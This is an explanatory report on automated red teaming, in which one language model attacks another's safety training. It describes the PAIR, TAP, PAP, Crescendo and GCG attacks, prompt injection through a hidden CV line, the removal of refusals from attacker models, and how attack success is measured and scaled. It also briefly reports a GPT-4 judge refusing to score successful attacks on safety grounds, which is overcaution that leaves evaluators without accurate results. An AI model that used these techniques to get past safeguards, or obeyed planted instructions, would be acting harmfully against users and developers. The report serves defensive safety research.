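# Language models as automated attackers on the safety training of other language models

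## How one language model attacks another

In automated red teaming, one language model searches for inputs that make another misbehave. The term "red teaming" comes from security work, where it means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. People red-teamed early chatbots by hand, typing in requests and noting which ones produced harmful answers. Since 2022, researchers have given more and more of this task to language models, which can write an attack, read the reply and revise the attack without human help.

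Most of these attacks target a model's safety training. A language model learns its abilities by predicting huge amounts of text, some of it dangerous or abusive. Developers therefore train the model further before release so that it answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful ones, such as requests for help with a weapon.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It usually combines two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model answers malicious requests itself, and the training makes the safe answers more likely. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the common form of reinforcement learning, in which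 the reward comes from human preferences.

Safety training changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its abilities intact. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open models by briefly training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples, and the models kept their general capabilities. A model whose refusals have been removed in this way is called an unlocked model.

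A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. It works through the model's input alone. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

Besides training models to refuse, providers add content filters around them, as the KU Leuven security researchers of Blue41 point out. A filter can block an answer that the model should not have given. When Russinovich and his co-authors attacked Google's Gemini service, the model sometimes complied and a filter then blocked the answer. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on whether it attacks the model alone or a finished product.

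### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys as though the recruiter had written the line.

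Approving a job applicant is not a harmful act, so a model with flawless refusal training could still follow an instruction planted in a CV. The failure is that the model followed an instruction from the wrong source. The victim is the person using the model, who has done nothing wrong, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the adversary. Here the adversary never uses the system directly. According to David C, the weakness arises because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely.

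*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. An indirect injection arrives in third-party material, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. A direct injection comes from the user, who tries to override the instructions of the developer who built the application. To defend against both, OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's and the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything a tool returns. This training differs from teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to modify a virus.

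Writers use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Blue41 treat jailbreaking as the adversary's goal and prompt injection as one way of reaching it, while Peng and colleagues list injection among the strategies for jailbreaking. The two may share a mechanism. In June 2026 Willison described research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which text written in the style of a model's own private reasoning could override its training. Rewording the text to remove that style cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. Even so, findings about prompt injection may not hold for jailbreaking, and the published evidence about GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built, mainly concerns prompt injection. Training GPT-Red took more computing power than any other documented safety effort.

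### The attack loop

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure in a form that later work has kept. An attacker model writes the attacks, a target model receives them, and a judge, which is a model or a rule, decides whether each attack worked. The experimenter gives the attacker a goal, which is a piece of harmful content that the target should refuse to produce. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores the exchange. If the attack failed, the attacker receives the message, reply and score before writing another message. The cycle ends when the judge reports a success or the allowed attempts run out.

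Chao and colleagues state the problem compactly. Write *P* for the attacker's message, *R* for the reply, and *q_T*(*P*) for the probability distribution from which the target *T* draws its reply to *P*. The attacker's task is to

find *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* ~ *q_T*(*P*),

and JUDGE takes the value 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The symbol ~ means "drawn from". Since the reply is a draw, the same message can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next unless the experimenter removes the randomness from the target's settings.

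The attacker model supplies the ideas and wording for the attack. Many models refuse to do this because their refusal training also covers requests to write attacks. Early experimenters avoided this problem by choosing attackers with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues unlocked their attackers to stop them from refusing, so that a weak result would reflect limited ability rather than refusal.

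The attacker learns mainly from the target's replies. Wallace and colleagues measured how much these replies help by giving an attacker a fixed number of queries to use either for independent attempts or in sequence, with each attempt building on the results of the last. The sequential attacker broke the target on a larger share of the test problems, and its lead was greatest when it had many queries. The problems were direct prompt injections, but the comparison isolates the effect of feedback from the target. An attack revised in response to the target's answers is called an adaptive attack.

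The judge guides the attacker and determines when to stop during the attack, and a judge is also needed afterwards to count how many attacks really worked. Panfilov and colleagues use the unlocked attacker as its own judge during the attack and an independent judge for the final count. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, serving as judge, sometimes wrote that the target had completed the harmful task but refused to mark the attack as a success, on the ground that doing so would break its own safety rules, so they added a second judge to review the first.

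### Black-box and white-box access

The loop needs only the ability to send messages and read replies. Attacks limited to this are called black-box attacks, and they work on any model the public can use. A white-box attacker can also inspect the target's weights (the numbers set during training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that anyone who learns a model's weights and architecture can launch more powerful attacks.

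The best-known white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to assemble a string of characters that it appends to a harmful request. The string usually means nothing to a human reader, so a filter that looks for improbable text can easily detect it. Finding the string also takes a lot of computation. Chao and colleagues ran GCG with about 256,000 queries per request and jailbroke Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 56% of the requests. Their own black-box attacker jailbroke the same model on 88%, using an average of ten queries per success.

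That result is not a general rule. Panfilov and colleagues consider language-model attackers typically less effective than white-box algorithms, and a target that withstands a language-model attacker may still fall to a white-box algorithm. The line between black-box and white-box attacks is also less sharp than the terms suggest. GPT-Red queries its targets as a black-box attacker would, but during training it often receives the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of its own reply, which an outsider would not ordinarily see.

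### From test questions to conversations

Researchers used one language model to attack another before the loop was developed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on a model named Gopher. They had another copy of Gopher write half a million questions, put each one to the chatbot, and used a smaller model to flag offensive replies. This automated process found offensive replies to 18,444 questions, or 3.7% of the total.

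They then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew out offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became much less varied. The same word appeared in 78% of them, because the attacker had settled on a single pattern that worked. Anyone who trains an attacker still faces this trade-off between success and diversity.

The 2022 experiment provides little evidence about refusal training. The chatbot was an ordinary language model given a written introduction on how to behave, and the questions were aimed more at finding lapses in conversation than at getting help that it was withholding. The next methods appeared in late 2023 and targeted commercial assistants that developers had trained to refuse.

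Four of those methods recur throughout later research. The first, from October 2023, is Chao and colleagues' loop, which they named Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It repeatedly rewrites a single message based on the target's replies. The researchers ran thirty chains of attempts in parallel, each at most three messages long, because many short chains worked better than a few long ones.

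Two months later, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) replaced PAIR's chain of attempts with a tree in *Tree of Attacks*. In their method, TAP, the attacker writes several variants at each step. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and only the best of the rest go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of harmful requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. The team also tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with each part removed in turn. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%. Without the discarding step, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

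The third method, PAP, relies entirely on persuasion. Zeng, Lin and colleagues described it in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (January 2024). They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority or to emotion, and trained a model to rewrite a harmful request using whichever technique they named. Each rewrite is tried once, and if it fails, the next attempt uses a different technique. With ten trials per request, PAP succeeded more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

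Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the fourth method, Crescendo, in April 2024. The conversation begins with harmless questions related to the subject and moves towards the attacker's goal in small steps, each referring back to something the target has just written. No single message has to look malicious, so an input filter has little to detect. The researchers first carried out the attack by hand, then automated it by having a language model write the questions. They report that on a standard set of harmful requests, the automated version outperformed four earlier methods, including PAIR, by 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71% on Gemini Pro.

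These numbers come from different judges, budgets and sets of requests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, PAIR broke the smallest Llama 2 chat model on 4% of requests, while PAP broke it on more than 92% of a different set. The scoring may explain part of the gap. The target probably explains some of it too, since its training may have prepared it for some styles of attack much better than for others.

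All four are still in use. Panfilov and colleagues ran them together in 2025 as stand-ins for human red-teamers because they rely on the kinds of tricks people use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the PAIR work, presents PAIR as a general template for red teaming, and *TRAP* (2026) combines tree search with reinforcement learning. The larger change since 2024 is that the attacker can now direct the search. In PAIR and TAP, the researchers wrote the procedure and the attacker filled in the messages. GPT-Red has a command line and a tool for querying the target, and it can decide when to branch, edit an old attack or submit.

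### Why developers build automated attackers

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, and their work exposes them to a lot of unpleasant text. Automated attackers are fast and cheap. PAIR, for example, took an average of 34 seconds and less than three cents to find a jailbreak for Vicuna. A developer can therefore test a model far more often and on many more topics. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes a trained attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's web-browsing agent so that engineers can patch them before criminals exploit them.

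The need for training data has become at least as strong a motive for automating attacks. A developer can make a model more robust by training it on attacks, but a fixed collection soon loses its value because the model learns to resist those patterns and stays vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues for automation partly because human exercises produce useful examples, but not in the volume or variety that training requires. An automated attacker can keep producing new examples, including when it trains alongside its targets, known as self-play.

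The same qualities worry the people who build these tools. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that automated attacks scale, can be run by someone with no understanding of language models, and work even when a model's weights are secret. Researchers have made different decisions about what to publish. Zeng and colleagues released their list of persuasion techniques, but other researchers must apply to see the jailbreaks. Microsoft added its Crescendo tool to PyRIT, a public toolkit for red teaming. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that adversaries can't use the malicious skills it trained into the model.

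That secrecy covers only the strongest attackers. Blue41 note that anyone can download capable open models with the safety training already removed. Someone who wants harmful help that such a model can give doesn't need to jailbreak anything. Jailbreaking is worth the trouble when the target can do something that the freely available models cannot, and an open model without safety training can then serve as the attacker.

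### Attacker strength and target resistance

An attack's success depends on the target's resistance and the attacker's strength, which combines the skill of the attacking model with the quality of the search around it. Panfilov and colleagues propose that, for reasonably capable targets, success depends mainly on the difference between strength and resistance. Early experiments show the effect of each. PAIR, using the same attacking model throughout, broke Vicuna on 88% of requests, GPT-4 on 48% and Claude 2 on none, so the differences came from the targets. TAP did better than PAIR against GPT-4, and since the target was the same, the gain came from the attacking side.

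Models may get better at both attacking and resisting attacks with each generation. A more capable model, once unlocked, may write better attacks. It may also be harder to attack, because it may follow its safety guidelines more closely and recognise a user's intent more often, and its developers will have had another year to train it. So a model's success against older attackers or older targets may not carry over to models of its own generation.

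## How attack success is measured

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed, but they differ on what counts as one attack. Some count each attempt separately, while others count each harmful request once and treat it as a success if any attempt at it worked. For the same attacker and target, the per-request rate can be twenty times the per-attempt rate.

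### Three versions of the rate

The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, such as the 3.7% that Perez and colleagues found in 2022. The per-request rate is the share of requests for which the attacker succeeds at least once within N attempts. PAIR's 88% against Vicuna is a per-request rate, with up to 90 attempts at each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the two rates ASR@1 and ASR@N in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

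Some studies also pool results across several attackers and targets, and count a request as successful if any attacker got any target to comply with it. The 97.14% often quoted for reasoning models as attackers is a pooled rate. It means that almost every request succeeded for at least one pair of attacker and target, so it is a poor guide to how often a particular attacker breaks a particular target.

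The same behaviour can produce very different success rates, depending on how attempts are counted. Suppose each attempt at each request has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the attacker breaks about 40% of requests within 25 attempts. Pooling four attackers and five targets, with 25 attempts for each of the 20 pairings, gives 500 attempts per request. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99%.

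The per-request rate also depends on how the successes are spread. Suppose that half the requests succeed at 4% per attempt and the other half never do. The average attempt still succeeds 2% of the time. Within 25 attempts, however, the attacker breaks 64% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, which is 32% of all requests. The gap widens with more attempts:

| Attempts per request | Every request at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
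|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 40% | 32% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The per-attempt success rate alone isn't enough to predict how a model will hold up against a persistent attacker, and it can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One used a model trained to write attack strings, and the other made random changes to the letters of the request. The trained model succeeded more often with one attempt per request, but by 15 attempts the random changes were more successful.

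The arithmetic above assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker's chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5.

### How success grows with more attempts

The simplest way to study persistence is to leave out the attacker model and retry each request many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each, with randomly altered capitals, letter order and characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With random changes, the rate reached 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000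 attempts.

The growth looked regular enough to predict. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = *a* · N^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Using only the first 1,000 text attempts, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though the forecasts ran low for the models that turned out most vulnerable.

Feng and colleagues offered an explanation for the regularity. Each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and they assumed that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaging over the requests gives, for large N,

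ASR@N ≈ 1 − *C* · N^(−*α*),

where *C* is a constant and *α* depends on how many requests are almost unbreakable. The more of these there are, the smaller *α* is and the more slowly the rate climbs. From 100 attempts per request, the formula predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points across twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate at face value, missed by 12.04 points. It treats a request that survived 100 attempts as one that will survive forever.

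Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. They call their attacks prompt injections, but these are strings added to a harmful request, which this report calls jailbreaks. Without these strings, the share of requests still unbroken after *k* samples shrank polynomially, in proportion to *k*^(−*ν*). With strings from GCG or AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, it could shrink much faster, in proportion to *k*^(−*ν*) · e^(−*μk*).

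Halder and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by the requests the target is most likely to refuse. If the target is almost certain to refuse some of them, the curve rises more slowly. If the attack gives even these requests some minimum chance of not being refused, the exponential term eventually dominates. The experiments in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* cover models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from the polynomial curve, while a much stronger GPT model stayed close to it. Halder and colleagues conclude that the form of growth depends on the strength of the attack relative to the target's safety training.

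*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this reading of the exponential. The study used five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard set. For most tests, Biroli added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which needs white-box access. Biroli also checked the method on one model with random character changes. The main experiments sampled 300 replies to each of 100 variations. A further run on two of the models tried 10,000 variations with one reply each.

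Under a true power law the exponent stays fixed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, and a stricter judge gave a similar climb from 0.13 to 0.65. Biroli's alternative borrows from the physics of particles escaping from traps. The chance of a harmful reply is

*p* = e^(−*r* − *v*/*T*), capped at 1,

where *r* is a barrier belonging to the request, *v* is a barrier that changes with each random variation, and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the replies. After fitting this model to 100 variations, Biroli predicted the share of Qwen2.5-7B's requests that would remain unbroken at budgets up to 10,000. The typical error was about 23%, compared with almost a factor of two for the formula of Feng and colleagues.

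Biroli argues that the exponential appears because every test set has a hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on the others, the curve shows only the decline for that one request, which is exponential whatever the model. When Biroli tested larger subsets of the requests, the shift to an exponential came later, as this explanation predicts. This is a good reason not to treat an exponential curve as a property of the target model, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Biroli used random changes rather than the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues studied.

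The more important limit for automated attackers is that the trap model does not describe iterative attacks such as PAIR, as Biroli states. The other formulas also assume repeated, independent sampling. None of them can safely forecast what an attacker that learns from its failures will do with ten times the budget.

### Counting calls and computation

Attempts also differ in how many queries and how much computation they use. Ordinary ASR counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of extra queries it took. Other researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) used FLOPs to compare four kinds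 of attack: optimisation, self-refinement, repeated sampling and genetic search. They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite prompts were generally more successful than optimisation-based attacks given the same computation.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. They give the example of one model that complies on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, though the second takes ten times the effort to break. In their experiments, PAIR succeeded within ten queries on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 97% against the largest, but reaching 50% took 2.5 times as much computation against the largest.

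Some of that extra computation comes from running a bigger model, because the measure includes the target's own computation. With GCG, the computation needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold between the model with half a billion parameters and the one with 7 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so size alone accounts for most of the increase. An outsider who attacks a commercial model doesn't run the target and usually can't find out how much computation it uses.

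In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure black-box attacks by the number of calls to the target. Every such attack has to make these calls, anyone can count them, and providers limit them and monitor them for abuse. The team compared eleven attacks this way, using small open models for those that needed an attacker model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but after 100 calls Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Across five targets, the average success rate within 100 calls was 81.3% for random changes, 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR.

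A stronger attacker model might have reversed that result, but it still shows why studies of language-model attackers need random retrying as a baseline. Without one, success that came from the number of attempts may be mistaken for the attacker's skill. Studies should also count calls to the attacker separately. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and embeds them in a new scenario, averaged 98.7% success with only 3.9 calls to the target, but it made many calls to the attacker first.

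### Judge error

Every version of ASR relies on a judge, and a judge can be wrong in either direction. Some replies sound compliant but contain nothing harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

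Other replies begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. Keyword matching counts these as failures because the refusal phrase is there. More careful scoring can make the same mistake. The language-model judge in this study followed a rubric named StrongREJECT, which calculates

score = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *s* and *c* rate specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and *r* is 1 if the judge considers the reply a refusal and 0 if not. If the opening apology leads the judge to set *r* to 1, the score is zero no matter what follows.

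A judge can also be stricter than another on one attack and more lenient on a different one. Nguyen and colleagues' third method, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, far above the language-model judge's figure. For an attack that wraps the request in science fiction, the classifier gave 0% and the language-model judge gave 37.3%. Irrelevant text in a reply can also mislead judges, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JailMeter*.

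Biroli's study includes a rare check of automated judges against human judgement. Two judges scored the same 12 million replies from Qwen2.5-3B. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 replies from a separate run of 4 million by hand, in a blind audit. Only 14% of the replies Granite flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench and 88% for replies that both flagged. But HarmBench missed more of the harmful replies. Of those that at least one judge had flagged, it caught 30%, while Granite caught 85%.

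The audit also found harm in 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed as harmless. The judges had passed 3.8 million replies in total, so at that rate they missed about 119,000 harmful ones and caught about 29,000. Three replies are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of its confidence interval, about 1%, would mean the judges missed more than they caught. Granite's total may therefore have been roughly right even though most of its individual flags were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge can match the true overall success rate and still misjudge individual replies.

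False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies. Over 100 independent attempts, that error rate would make 76% (1 − 0.986^100) of such requests appear to have been attacked successfully, even if the target never gave a harmful answer. False alarms can also hide real weaknesses, because a search normally stops at its first apparent success. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand and reclassified the false ones as failures. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the success rate then plateaued because searches had stopped too early, which made the attack look as if it had reached its limit.

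### Refusal rate and robustness

HarmBench and AdvBench consist of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything, including harmless questions, would have an ASR of zero. A model too weak to write a useful answer would also have a low ASR if the judge requires specific and convincing content. A fair test therefore also needs harmless requests, to show whether the model still helps when it should, and some measure of what the model could do if it complied.

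A single refusal of a plain request is also weak evidence of robustness. Llama 2-7B refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests when they asked each one once, without an attack. When they repeated each request 100 times with the same wording, the language-model judge labelled at least one answer harmful for half the requests. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. The researchers suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without eliminating them.

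Sometimes a low score reflects the way a model refuses. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that uses the target's replies to choose its next strategy, succeeded on 38.5% and 16.0% of requests on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. ReNeLLM, another attack, succeeded on at least 97% of the same requests on both. He et al. suspect that AutoDAN-Turbo scored lower because the models' refusals were so uniform that they provided little information for choosing the next strategy.

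### What a comparison across generations must hold fixed

To find out whether newer models resist attack better than older ones, a researcher has to change the target model and keep the rest of the experiment the same, including the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to elicit than other harms, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between categories of harm. A newer benchmark with a different mix of topics could therefore make an unchanged model look safer or more vulnerable.

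Comparing two generations of a model also requires giving each the same number of attempts, counted the same way. If attacks on both end up succeeding nearly 100% of the time, plotting success against the number of attempts can still show that one took much longer to break. The same judge should score both sets of replies. Its errors may still not cancel out, because the newer model may refuse in a different style, so someone should read a sample of replies from each model, including some that the judge passed.

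The choice of attacker matters because safety training can help against one attack and not another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B before and after extra safety training. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Keeping the same set of attackers isolates the change in the targets. Showing whether attackers have improved requires running old and new attackers against the same targets, so a study comparing the pace of attack and defence needs old and new versions of both attackers and targets.

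The attacker's level of access to the model is the easiest test condition to overlook. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because a real attacker would do the same. A later study that left the filter on could report a lower ASR for a newer Gemini model even if its safety training was no better.

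## The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues used a single procedure to test more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with weak and strong models in both roles. They posted the first version of their paper in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They then expanded it from two attack methods to four, changed "Laws" in the title to "Trends", and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

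The capability gap is the attacker's general capability minus the target's, with both measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. One hypothesis is that an attack's success depends on this gap. If so, attacks will succeed more often whenever the models available to attackers improve faster than the models they attack, and a person whose ability stays the same will slowly lose the ability to break new models. There is clear evidence that more capable models make better attackers, but weaker evidence that the gap itself decides the outcome.

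### The experiment

The researchers tested 22 unlocked attackers against 29 targets that still had their refusal training, for a total of 638 pairs. Each attacker used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore measured per request rather than per attempt.

Fifty requests is a small sample for any single pair. If an attacker succeeds on 31% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The evidence comes from the pattern across hundreds of pairs, although those pairs share only 22 attackers and 29 targets.

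The results would mean little if the attackers' refusal training had not been removed. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, a capable open model, as an attacker with its refusal training intact. It produced a usable attack for only 16% to 21% of 100 harmful goals, depending on the target, and refused or stopped partway through the rest. An experiment with such attackers could even find that more capable models attack less successfully, if their developers had trained them more thoroughly to refuse.

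Unlocking removes a model's tendency to refuse but doesn't train it to attack. The experiment compares general-purpose models, but a small model trained to attack can do far better than its general capability suggests.

### More capable attackers

An attacker's average attack success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report a correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, either of which is high for 22 models of different sizes and families.

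Since each attacker also judged its own attempts, a stronger model might have succeeded by scoring its attempts more accurately rather than by writing better ones. Experiments that varied the judge separately from the attacker suggested that the gain came mainly from the attacker's own ability.

Attack success correlated more strongly with MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences than with scores in other subjects. Panfilov and colleagues connect this with persuasion. They recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, since those abilities may make a model a dangerous attacker.

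That reading is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. A model that does well in psychology usually does well in chemistry too, and with 22 attackers it is hard to tell which of two closely related scores better predicts success. The choice of methods may also have favoured persuasion, since PAP relies entirely on it and Crescendo depends on steering a conversation. Success with an attack that hid requests in computer code might correlate with different scores.

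Weak attackers may also fail because they can't carry out the attack method. All four methods require the attacker to follow long instructions, keep track of the goal and learn from the target's replies, and a small model can fail at these tasks before its skill at persuasion matters.

### More capable targets

More capable targets were harder to break. The researchers excluded four early Llama models and fitted a line relating capability to vulnerability for the remaining 25 targets. The line explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83).

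More capable models may resist attacks better because they follow their safety guidelines more closely and recognise a user's intent more often. If so, a developer can build on both abilities, but neither protects a model that has no guidelines.

The straight line for attackers averages over easy and hard targets, and the line for targets averages over weak and strong attackers. A single formula combines the attacker's and target's scores to predict the result for a particular pair.

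### The formula

The formula uses logits, which stretch a scale that runs from 0 to 1. For a score *x*,

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.50 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, and a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Near the top of the scale, a gain of one percentage point counts for more than it does in the middle. This makes sense for a test on which the last few questions are the hardest to get right.

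The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and for the median target Panfilov and colleagues give

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and logit(ASR) is −0.79, which corresponds to an ASR of about 31%. The attacker would therefore succeed on about three in ten requests within 25 attempts.

If the target stays at 0.80, raising the attacker's benchmark score from 0.70 to 0.85 triples the ASR. At 0.70, the attacker's logit is 0.85, so the gap is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit(ASR) of −1.72, which is an ASR of about 15%. At 0.85, the attacker's logit is 1.73 and the gap is 0.35, which gives a logit(ASR) of −0.19 and an ASR of about 45%.

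An attacker that scores 0.80 gets four questions right for each one wrong, so its odds are 4 to 1. A slope of 1.73 means that doubling the attacker's odds multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3, while doubling the target's odds divides the odds of a successful attack by the same factor.

Under the formula, equal logit gains by the attacker and the target therefore cancel out. Suppose the attacker's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, a gain of 0.54 logits, and the target's rises by the same amount, from 0.80 to about 0.87. The gap is still −0.54 and the ASR is still 15%.

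The same change in logits can correspond to different changes in percentage points. If the target had gained ten points, as the attacker did, it would have reached 0.90, the gap would have widened to −0.81, and the ASR would have dropped to about 10%. Comparing the progress of attackers and targets by subtracting their benchmark scores will therefore give a different answer from this formula.

### Does the gap itself matter?

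The formula treats the attacker's gains and the target's gains as interchangeable. That is a strong assumption, and fitting the formula to a single target can't test it.

Take one target. Its MMLU-Pro score is a single number, so only the attacker's score changes as the researchers move from one attacker to the next. Write *a* for the attacker's logit score, *t* for the target's, *k* for the slope and *b* for the intercept. Then

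logit(ASR) = *k*(*a* − *t*) + *b* = *k*·*a* + (*b* − *k*·*t*).

The part in the last bracket is constant, so fitting the curve determines *k* and the bracket's total value, but not how much of that total comes from *t*. Replacing the target's benchmark score with any other number would change *b* but leave the fit equally good, so the slope of 1.73 is a finding about attackers.

Evidence that the gap matters has to come from comparing targets. If results depend mainly on the gap, those for weak and strong targets should fall on roughly the same curve when plotted against the gap, and *b* should be about the same for every target.

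The curves align only loosely across targets. Panfilov and colleagues list the fitted slope and intercept for each target, and without the four early Llamas the intercepts range from −1.50 to 2.98. When attacker and target are equally capable (a gap of zero), these extremes correspond to ASRs of 18% and 95%.

The intercepts at the two ends of this spread differ by 4.48. With a slope of 1.73, an attacker would need 2.6 more logits of capability to make up that difference, which is equivalent to going from 50% to 93% on MMLU-Pro.

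The high R² for targets doesn't remove the difficulty. It shows that vulnerability falls as capability rises, but the fall may be steeper or shallower than the rise on the attacker's side. A more general formula would give each side its own coefficient:

logit(ASR) = *α*·*a* − *β*·*t* + *c*.

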